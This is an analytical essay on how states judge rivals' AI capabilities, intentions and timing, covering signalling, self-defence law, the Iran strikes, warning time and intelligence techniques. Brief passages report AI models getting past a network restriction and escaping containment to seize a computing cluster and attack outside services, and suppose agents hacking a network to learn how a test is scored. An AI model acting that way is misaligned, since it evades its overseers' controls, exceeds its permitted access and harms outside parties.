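A state that wants to be trusted can send a costly signal, an action with drawbacks that would deter a state with hostile aims from imitating it. Accepting inspections is such a signal if a hostile state would have more to hide. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might use signals to convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It adopts a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which depends on when a state incurs the cost of a signal and whether its later behaviour affects that cost.

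| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost falls now** | Sunk cost: the immediate expense of mobilising troops | Reducible cost: money placed in escrow, which the state recovers if it keeps its promise |
| **Cost falls later** | Instalment cost: the continuing expense of maintaining a base abroad | Tying hands: a public promise that would damage the state's reputation if broken |

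Sunk and instalment costs work poorly as reassurance from a state that expects to become dominant. An aggressive state gains everything that a restrained state would gain from avoiding a preventive attack, plus whatever it hopes to take from others once it is strong enough. It would therefore bear any cost that a restrained state would bear to calm its rivals, so the rivals cannot use that cost to tell the two apart.

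The other two kinds are more promising because they increase what a state would lose by attacking later. But Patell and Guest identify two problems, power shift and type shift. The power shift problem is that a signal sent now may not restrain a state that later becomes much stronger. Suppose a government would gain 10 from attacking a rival today but lose 30 in trade and alliances by breaking its promise not to, so the promise is believable. If AI later raised the gain to 200, and other countries had become too weak to inflict a loss of more than 15, the promise would no longer be believable. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country benefits. Money in escrow would not rely on voters or allies, but the deposit would have to exceed the gains from domination, and no government has tried anything like it on that scale.

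The type shift problem is that a state's aims may change as well as its power. New leaders may take office, or existing ones may come to want dominance once they can achieve it. In the earlier example, the analyst's estimate of the chance that the rival was revisionist fell to 8% after it accepted inspections. If a status quo state has a 20% chance of turning revisionist once it gains a large lead, the chance of facing a revisionist state by then is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.2, or about 26%. This removes most of the reassurance the inspections gave, even though the rival's original signal was honest.

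Repeated signals can help rivals track a state's changing aims, because each year that it accepts inspections provides new evidence. They help less when the balance of power may change, since a state can stop accepting inspections as soon as it no longer needs to.

Both problems are worst when a decisive advantage is certain to arrive, but few governments can be certain of that. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would reach it first, or that it would last. Patell and Guest argue that imperfect signals may then be enough, because they only have to reduce a rival's fear below the level that would justify a war.

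### How Washington and Beijing read each other

Patell and Guest write about American signals, but Beijing would face the same difficulties in reassuring Washington. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council aimed to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030. In the usual English translation, China is to become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation, but the Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would leave room for others. In their 2025 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies described a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

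The plan's call for closer integration of military and civilian AI work can support a suspicious view of China's intentions, while its target of a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year can support a more benign one. Almost any large country would like to lead in AI, so the goal of leading by 2030 is weak evidence of whether China is revisionist or wants to grow rich.

American analysts also study what the PLA writes about "intelligentized" warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and promised that China would never seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence. American analysts have good reason to take the military passage more seriously, because armed forces prepare for the wars they expect, while China could make the promise whatever it intended. But the passage mainly shows that Chinese officers think AI will matter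 in war, as American officers do. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, which it openly presented as an answer to China's advantage in numbers.

Chinese exercises that rehearse a blockade of Taiwan are better evidence of intent, because a state that wasn't considering coercion would have little reason to hold them. Whether they make China a revisionist state depends on the starting point. Beijing describes unification as recovering its own territory, while Washington would see the use of force as an attack on the status quo. An analyst therefore has to specify which change China might fight for, since a state that would fight for Taiwan may not want to fight for anything further away.

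An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, and the White House's AI Action Plan that July quoted the president calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". American officials may have meant market share and scientific prestige, but a Chinese analyst cannot rule out that "dominance" includes the power to coerce China. However, American politicians would probably promise to keep the lead whatever they planned to do with it, so this language is about as weak as evidence of American aims as the 2030 goal is of China's.

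Chinese analysts may also credit Washington with more control over American companies than it has. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who studied how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by an American company and the achievement was in a game. Their view has been easier to defend since 2025, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But Xiao's finding concerns military researchers, and if Yarhi-Milo's pattern holds in Beijing, China's top leaders may rely on different evidence.

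Older suspicions affect how each side interprets new events. By 2012, a decade before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, Chinese officials were describing American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth", according to a former White House official whom Yarhi-Milo quotes. Washington says the chip restrictions are meant to limit Chinese military power. Someone who already believed in the ploy would see them as confirmation, and could point out that they also hurt companies with no military business. American officials who expect deception from China may likewise dismiss a Chinese offer of talks as an attempt to buy time. Brzezinski and Vance differed in the same way over Ethiopia, though they worked for the same president and read the same reports.

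### When an AI acts without orders

In all these cases, the analyst can at least assume that somebody chose the act. Autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, weaken that assumption. The OpenAI model that got around a network restriction in September 2026 reached only a public chatbot, and the company stopped the run. If such a model had reached a Chinese ministry's network instead, analysts in Beijing would have seen an American company's system testing Chinese defences, and many would have suspected an official operation.

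The developer might not know the cause at first either. If a company's AI agents broke into a foreign network during a test of their hacking skills, the company could need days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. If the victim asked officials in the company's home country during that time, the officials could sincerely deny any involvement and be wrong. The agents' purpose could also mislead investigators, because an agent might break in only to find out how its test was scored, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to guess that motive.

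An analyst should be less confident about what an intrusion means because it could be an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of revisionist states and 5% of status quo states would order a certain kind of intrusion. Detecting one would raise the estimated probability that a rival is revisionist from 30% to 63%. If there were also a 15% chance that the rival's agents would carry out such an intrusion without orders, whatever the state's aims, the estimate would rise only to 42%.

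A government could exploit this uncertainty by ordering an attack and blaming a runaway agent. The victim would therefore learn more from how the government responded afterwards. An innocent government could make the developer stop the agents, hand over their logs and let the victim's experts question the engineers. A government that had ordered the attack would find this harder, because the logs might contain the order. But a refusal would be ambiguous, since an innocent government might also refuse if the logs could reveal how the developer built its frontier model.

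## Judging how soon a threat could arrive

A government that suspects a rival of hostile aims has to judge how soon the rival could do harm, because that determines whether it can wait for better evidence. Timing also matters in law. Many lawyers accept some pre-emptive force, which is used against an attack that a state believes is about to happen, but few accept preventive force, which is used to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Governments that attack for preventive reasons therefore tend to call their attacks pre-emptive.

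### When the law allows a state to strike first

The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it in December 1837, and Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that even then, British forces could do no more than the need required.

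The UN Charter of 1945 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether this allows a state to act before it is attacked. Mary Ellen O'Connell, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, thinks pre-emptive strikes are unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised them. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) takes the less strict view that a state may also respond to an imminent attack.

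An AI programme would almost never meet Webster's test. An army usually has to gather near a border before it invades, but a company that trains a model able to disable power grids does nothing outside its data centre that looks like preparation for war. A state might meet the test if it found hostile code inside its power stations and knew that the order to activate it was imminent. By then the state might have only seconds, too late to act against the programme that produced the code.

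After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration argued that the traditional test was out of date. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, observed that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of forces, but said that terrorists and "rogue states" would use weapons they could hide and deliver without warning. The administration therefore claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", and held that the case for acting grew stronger as the threat grew. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* describes this as an attempt to expand the classic doctrine.

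The point about concealment applies well to software. But a test that lets a large enough threat justify action despite doubt about its timing would cover almost any frontier AI programme in an unfriendly country, and Beijing could apply it to OpenAI as easily as Washington could apply it to DeepSeek. The strategy's one limit is its contrast between rogue states and the Soviet Union, which it called a "generally status quo, risk-averse adversary" that the United States had been able to deter. Whether the strategy would justify an attack on a rival's AI programme therefore depends on a judgement of the rival's intentions, with all the weaknesses of such judgements.

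Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a test between the two in 2012. His sixteen principles concern self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. To decide whether an attack is imminent, a state would consider how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it would continue a pattern of attacks, how much damage it would do, and whether the state is likely to have a later chance to act effectively with less harm to others. The state would not need to know exactly where or how the attack would come. The British government adopted these factors in 2017.

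*Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense* (Akande and Liefländer, 2013) found that the exact content of all three requirements remained somewhat unclear. One difficulty is that the damage an attack would do has no bearing on how soon it will come. If a state may treat a more damaging attack as more imminent, imminence becomes a measure of expected harm and no longer restrains anyone who fears the worst. Critics also objected that Bethlehem had drawn on discussions with officials from a limited number of governments, which is weak evidence of what states generally accept as law.

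For an AI programme, the likely damage could be enormous, and analysts would mostly be guessing at the probability of an attack. A pattern of attacks might exist if the rival's hackers were already active, though breaking into networks to prepare for a crisis does not usually count as an armed attack. Bethlehem's question about whether there will be a later chance to act is more useful, because the answer depends on warning time, which an analyst can at least estimate.

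### Capability, fielding and decision

People who ask how soon a threat could arrive may mean different events. A rival reaches a capability when one of its models can do a task such as breaking into a well-defended network in a test. It fields the capability once its armed forces can use the model on demand. An attack happens only if its leaders then decide to launch one, which they may never do.

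These events can be years apart for a weapon system and weeks apart for a cyber operation. They also do not have to come in a fixed order, since leaders may decide on a war before building the means for it.

Analysts can badly exaggerate a threat if they treat reaching a capability, fielding it and using it to attack as one event. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 60% chance of reaching a capability within two years, a 50% chance of fielding it in that time if it does, and a 5% chance of then ordering an attack. The chance of an attack within two years is 1.5%. An official who heard only the 60% figure might think an attack was forty times as likely as it is.

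### The strikes on Iran's nuclear programme

The attacks on Iran since June 2025 show how governments judge the timing of a threat under pressure. Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said that Iran could have produced a nuclear weapon within a year, or even within a few months. His defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel.

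American intelligence agencies had described the danger differently. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a first device. CNN reported in June that American agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make and deliver a bomb. These estimates can all be true because each describes a different event.

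| Event | What American agencies thought of Iran before the strikes | The equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a capability | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one device in under a week | A model can carry out the attack in a test |
| Fielding it | A deliverable weapon in up to three years | Armed forces can use the model when ordered |
| Deciding to use it | No order even to build a weapon | Leaders order an attack |

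Both sides could cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2025 that Iran was "not far" from having a nuclear weapon but did not have one. After Israel attacked, he said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. But the agency's board had found on 12 June that Iran was in breach of its obligations, and Iran held about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. By September, as Opinio Juris noted, the IAEA could no longer account for that uranium, so the strikes that damaged the programme had also made it harder to assess.

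Most lawyers who commented publicly thought Israel had not shown that an attack was imminent. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, argued within hours that states have no right of preventive self-defence against a weapons programme (summarised by Just Security). Under a standard more generous to Israel, he still found "little evidence" that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to a nuclear attack once it could carry one out (quoted in Al Jazeera's *Are Israel's attacks against Iran legal?*). Even if it had, he did not see how force that day could have been the only option. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, also concluded that the strikes were not lawful self-defence.

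The Lieber Institute also published the opposite view. *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that imminence can depend on context as well as time, and that Israel met the requirement given its intelligence on Iranian plans. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, applies Bethlehem's factors and reaches the same conclusion. It argues that Israel was entitled to assume that Iran would fire a nuclear warhead as soon as it had produced one.

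That assumption is the weakest part of the case for imminence, because it treats the ability to attack as a decision to attack. Several hostile and secretive governments have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945, and none has used one in war. Iran's ballistic missile attacks on Israel in 2024 showed that it was willing to attack with conventional weapons, but a nuclear attack on a country that almost certainly has nuclear weapons of its own would have invited a far worse reply. The risk of waiting is a better argument for the strikes. Outsiders may never see the order to attack, and if they wait for proof of it, they may lose their last chance to prevent enormous loss of life.

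Lawyers call this the "last window of opportunity", and some would allow a state to act when it faces a committed attacker and will soon be unable to defend itself. It is hard to know which window is the last, and a window can depend more on the striking state's opportunity than on the target's progress. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, so June 2025 was a good time to attack however far the nuclear programme had advanced.

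On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. The Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026) lists Iran's political and military leaders, its missile programme and its nuclear programme among the targets. After the June strikes, Donald Trump had declared that they had "obliterated" the nuclear facilities. Appleton, in *Tehran at High Noon*, says the American case combined intelligence that Iran was considering attacks on American targets with a closing window created by its nuclear and missile work, and he considers this case "not frivolous". But it is hard to see why Iran's nuclear work would be closing that window by February unless Iran had rebuilt very quickly or Trump's claim was wrong.

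McBrien (2026) reports in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* that the United States again claimed self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel in its letter to the Security Council. A legal memorandum, apparently from the State Department and available from the Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, relies on a different argument, that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least 2024. If two states are already at war, neither has to show that the next attack is imminent. O'Connell had rejected a similar argument about June 2025, because armed conflict requires an exchange of organised fighting and she saw none when Israel attacked.

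Reactions to the second campaign largely resembled those to the first. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no Iranian attack was imminent, even in the broadest sense of the word. According to the same report, Oman's foreign minister, the main mediator, had said hours before the strikes that Iran had agreed never to possess material for a bomb. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* criticised the American letter. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the campaign but acknowledges that much of the legal academy disagrees.

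The Iranian precedent suggests that better evidence would not settle an argument about AI. Inspectors had weighed Iran's uranium to a fraction of a kilogram, far more precisely than anyone can measure a rival's AI. Governments still disagreed about whether to attack, mainly because they disagreed about what Iran's leaders would do with a weapon. A government that feared a rival's AI could also copy the legal arguments for attacking Iran, by claiming that it would soon be too late to act or that years of mutual hacking amounted to a conflict already under way.

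### Working out warning time

Warning time is the time left to respond after a state has detected and confirmed a danger. An analyst who also wants to know whether a response would be ready has to subtract the time the response takes. If the danger is *T* months away, detection and confirmation take *D* months and the response takes *R* months, then

warning time = *T* − *D* − *R*.

Suppose a rival is between 6 and 24 months from a specific capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended military networks without human help. Detection takes 3 months and a response, such as repairing the most important networks, takes 6. If the rival needs only 6 months, warning time is 6 − 3 − 6 = −3 months, so the state finishes its repairs 3 months too late. If the rival needs 24 months, warning time is 24 − 3 − 6 = 15 months.

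The midpoint of that range is a comfortable margin of 6 months, but reporting only the midpoint would hide the chance of being too late. If every date between 6 and 24 months is equally likely, there is a 17% chance (3 in 18) that the capability will arrive within the 9 months the state needs to detect it and respond. Saving a month on detection reduces that risk as much as saving a month on the response. A state that cut its response to 3 months by preparing in advance would be ready even if the capability arrived in 6 months.

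The calculation also changes if the rival needs another 12 months to field the capability, or if automated research halves the rival's time to reach it.

| Event and pace | Months away | Warning time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the capability at the current pace | 6 to 24 | −3 to +15 |
| Fields it 12 months later | 18 to 36 | +9 to +27 |
| Reaches it with research twice as fast | 3 to 12 | −6 to +3 |
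| Fields it 12 months after that | 15 to 24 | +6 to +15 |

The state has time to respond in every case when a weapon system takes a year to field. For a cyber operation that needs almost no fielding, doubling the speed of research would raise the chance that the state would respond too late from 17% to 67%. The table has no row for the decision to attack because that decision follows no development schedule, and a government could make it an hour or years after fielding the weapon.

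The three months allowed for detection may be too short, since developers sometimes keep finished models to themselves for longer. A state could save time by responding before it has confirmed the threat, but it would then sometimes respond to a danger that did not exist. Such a mistake would waste some money if the state had repaired its own networks, but could start a war if it had bombed a data centre.

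### How far apart the forecasts are

The range of 6 to 24 months was an assumption, and real forecasts differ by much more. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. IFP, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, uses a doubling time of about 7 months. Moving from tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours to tasks that take 167 hours, a working month, would require about 3.4 doublings, or around 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one.

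The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published a far longer timeline in June 2026. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it arrives by 2050.

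These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a model could do a month's programming and still be a poor lawyer or manager. But a rival does not need AGI to attack a power grid, so an analyst who took 2050 as the date of danger could overlook a serious cyber threat. Treating the software trend as a forecast of AGI could instead lead an analyst to expect a military revolution next year. It is therefore better to forecast the particular capability in question than AGI. Even then, the analyst should check how closely the test behind the trend resembles the real operation.

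Automated AI research, in which models improve their successors, could bring any of these dates forward. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, though company leaders have commercial reasons to forecast rapid progress. A simple model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In an experiment on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Because the problem had a measurable score, the result is weaker evidence about research in which no one agrees on what counts as success.

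Automation has not yet clearly sped up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements suggest that a steeper trend began with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also considers the possibility that full automation would only maintain the current rate of progress, for instance because new gains become harder to find.

If research does accelerate, warning time could shrink after an analyst has reported it. Suppose the capability is 24 months away at today's pace, but after 12 months automation makes the rival's research three times as fast. The remaining 12 months of work then take 4, so the capability arrives in month 16, and warning time falls from 15 months to 7. The rival may not have built anything visible by satellite, since it could run the automated research on the chips it already had. Analysts would need to update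 the forecast whenever they learned that a rival's laboratories had automated more of their research.

### Is a slow approach or a fast race more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. In her volume with colleagues on the AGI race, she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore wants states to move through it quickly, and openly enough for others to follow their progress. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate crises and understand how a rival would read their actions.

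In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, blames the speed of change itself. Competition encourages companies and countries to neglect safety, and he thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to build up deterrence, diplomatic contacts and ways of avoiding accidents. He fears that with so little time, a government worried about its nuclear deterrent might strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, although by the definitions used here it would be preventive.

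Part of their disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, there will be no long ambiguous period that speed could shorten. But he also expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, which already looks too early. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed half the software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, on METR's strictest count.

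A hypothetical calculation illustrates the rest of the disagreement. If each month of ambiguity brought a 0.5% risk of war, the total risk would be 59% over 15 years but only 11% over two, which supports Kreps. But a faster race might make each month more dangerous, because governments would have less time to check alarming reports. If the monthly risk rose to 3.7%, two years would carry the same total risk as 15 years at 0.5%. Shortening the period from 15 years to two is therefore safer only if it raises the monthly risk less than about sevenfold. Nobody knows the real numbers, so logic alone can't settle the disagreement.

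The Iranian case gives Kreps some support. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021, and years of argument about how close it was to a bomb ended in two wars. But the openness she proposes, such as published test results and visible computing capacity, would mostly reveal capability. In June 2025 outsiders knew a good deal about Iran's capability but disagreed about its intentions. Openness can also give the weaker side a reason to act. In 1961 American officials announced that the Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear missiles, and the announcement was probably one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

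Kreps also assumes that the ambiguity ends when AGI arrives, which seems doubtful given METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. If governments cannot agree on whether a rival has AGI, getting there faster only makes them disagree sooner. Kreps acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up its programme while its rival stayed secretive.

New evidence has emerged for Brundage's argument about neglected safety since he made it. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. No government treated the attack as an act of war, so the case supports his fear of accidents more than his fear of a rushed first strike.

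A first strike also takes time to prepare. Israel and the United States had studied Iran's nuclear sites for many years before they attacked them. If a rival's AI advanced from harmless to dangerous within three months, other states might not know which buildings to hit or have forces ready. They would be more frightened than in a slow race but less able to act on that fear, at least against a target they had not already studied. Kreps and Brundage should both worry about a long period of suspicion, in which states plan attacks on each other's AI programmes, followed by a sudden acceleration that leads them to carry out those plans.

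## Combining uncertain judgements into one assessment

An analyst who has judged a rival's AI capability, aims and timing still has to combine those judgements into one assessment that a minister can act on. Walt identified four sources of threat in his theory but did not explain how to weigh them against each other, so two analysts can agree on every fact and still disagree about which rival is more dangerous.

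Two analysts can give two rivals the same scores from 0 to 10 and still disagree about which is more threatening. For example, Rival A might score 9 for aggregate power, 3 for proximity, 8 for offensive capability and 2 for hostile intentions, while Rival B scores 4, 4, 4 and 8. An analyst who weights the criteria equally finds A slightly more threatening, by 5.5 to 5. If her colleague gives intentions half the weight and splits the rest equally, B is more threatening, by 6 to 4.3. An offensive realist might give intentions no weight at all, which would make A much more threatening than B. More intelligence about the rivals would not settle the disagreement, because it is about the weights.

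Adding scores for capability and intent also makes a powerful friend look like a moderate threat. Multiplying them avoids this. If there is no chance that France would attack Britain, French nuclear weapons add nothing to the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a formula common in American security agencies. Threat here covers both capability and intent. The Federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb, not a literal equation, because the factors affect one another and adversaries adapt to defences.

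### Words for likelihood and confidence

Analysts usually report their judgements in words, and readers can take the same word to mean quite different probabilities. American agencies try to prevent this with Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which ties two sets of terms to percentages.

| Term | Alternative term | Chance |
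|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality of the sources and how much the analyst had to assume. An analyst can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give even odds that a rival is hiding a stronger model, but with low confidence because the only source is one defector. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two.

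The National Intelligence University (2024), which educates American intelligence officers, found in an internal critique from 2019 that confidence levels had confused analysts and their readers. Agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low", and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. The critique also questioned whether anyone can fully separate confidence from likelihood, since the same evidence determines both. In its example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that she has low confidence in this judgement. The statement makes no sense, because such poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

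Stating probabilities as numbers at least reduces misunderstanding. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 participants, whose understanding matched the intended probabilities better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Numbers are also easier to combine. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody is taught to do arithmetic with words such as "likely". If an attack requires three steps and each is likely once the previous one has happened, a reader may assume that the attack is likely too. By the directive's percentages, its chance is between 17% and 51%, which ranges from very unlikely to about even.

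### Structured techniques and how they have performed

Intelligence agencies also train analysts to follow set procedures. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Suppose a rival's leading AI company cancels the release of a new model. The model may have failed, the company may consider it too dangerous, or the armed forces may have claimed it. An analyst using ACH draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. Evidence that fits all three equally well, such as the company's silence, cannot help her choose, so she removes it. She then adds up only the negative ratings and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

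Ignoring the positive ratings can lead ACH to favour a poorly supported hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. ACH ranks that hypothesis below another with almost no support, because the evidence against the second is only mild. ACH also doesn't prompt analysts to consider how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

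To test the method, Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to train in ACH and then use it, or to work however they liked. Both groups judged which of four invented tribes a man belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each, so the researchers could calculate a correct answer with Bayes' rule.

The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this did not make its answers more accurate. Its average error was 26 percentage points, against 21 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totalled 100%. The average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

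The participants were mostly inexperienced analysts working on a puzzle with exact percentages, whereas real analysts face unreliable sources and rivals who lie. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier tests of ACH had assumed perfectly accurate evidence. The experiment therefore does not prove that ACH is useless in practice, but agencies adopted it without better evidence that it works. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an older experiment with a more complicated task, also gives ACH little support. It found that people's existing beliefs affected how they judged new evidence. According to Mandel and colleagues, ACH reduced this bias only among participants who were not analysts.

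Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than the method did. If someone gives four exclusive hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, subtracting 5 points from each brings the total from 120% down to 100%. Such corrections reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging within small groups achieved most of this gain. Part of the improvement was mechanical, since averaging also brought random guesses closer to the right answer. But averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only for the analysts' answers, so it drew on something they knew.

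Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the analysts share. If everyone assumes that a rival's best published model is the best it has, the average will be wrong by about as much as each estimate. A key-assumptions check is meant to catch such errors. Analysts list what has to be true for their conclusion to hold, ask how they know it, and work out what would change if it were false. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and to look for signs that it may be wrong.

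A red team argues against the assessment, often by playing the rival. Its members might explain how American talk of "dominance" in AI looks to an official in Beijing, or how they would hide a military programme inside a cloud company. They can think of possibilities that their colleagues missed, but they do not know the rival's secrets, and they usually share their colleagues' education and sources. Agencies have largely adopted such techniques because they seem sensible. Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more than most of them. Key-assumptions checks and red teams may well improve assessments, but there is little experimental evidence that they do.

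### A case with numbers

Suppose analysts are estimating the chance that a rival will use AI to shut down their country's power grid within two years. They see a 20–60% chance that the rival builds a capable model in that time. If it does, they see a 30–70% chance that its armed forces can use the model reliably when ordered. If the armed forces can, the analysts see a 10–50% chance that the rival's leaders order the attack. The figures are invented, but ranges this wide would be reasonable for AI.

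The chance of an attack is the product of the three probabilities. The low ends of the ranges give 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%. The high ends give 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, 35 times as much. The midpoints give 6%. Analysts following the directive could write that an attack is very unlikely, and add in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement because it depends mainly on guesses about the rival's leaders.

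The probability of each step has to be estimated on the assumption that the previous step has happened. A specialist on the rival's leadership, asked whether the leaders would attack, may picture them as they are today, without such a weapon. The same leaders might be bolder once they had one that worked.

| Judgement | Range | High end divided by low end | Chance of attack, with the other two at their midpoints |
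|---|---|---|---|
| The rival builds the model | 20–60% | 3 | 3–9% |
| Its armed forces can use it | 30–70% | 2.3 | 3.6–8.4% |
| Its leaders order an attack | 10–50% | 5 | 2–10% |

All three ranges are 40 percentage points wide, but the judgement about the leaders affects the result most, because each range's effect on a product depends on the ratio between its ends. That judgement is also the hardest to improve. Unpublished tests of the rival's new models, or a source inside its leading laboratory, could narrow the first range. Analysts could narrow the second by watching whether military hackers practise with the model and keep their access to the grid. Narrowing the third, which concerns the leaders, depends mainly on seeing behaviour that a state without hostile plans would avoid, and such behaviour may come late or not at all.

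Research from AI companies could narrow the first two ranges, but it too would reveal little about what a particular government wants. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security leaders, including Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, who said that "the problem is massive uncertainty". The paper lists technical questions that developers could help to answer, such as how much computing power a model needs to reach an important capability and how soon AI will speed up military research.

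One good piece of evidence could still greatly reduce the estimate. If tests showed that the chance of the model being built was only 20–30%, the highest possible estimate would fall from 21% to 10.5%. Evidence of danger is less decisive. Even if a spy proved that the rival already had the model, the chance of an attack would be between 3% and 35%. If the evidence instead proved that the leaders would attack as soon as they could, the chance would be between 6% and 42%. An analyst needs evidence of danger on all three judgements before a high estimate is secure.

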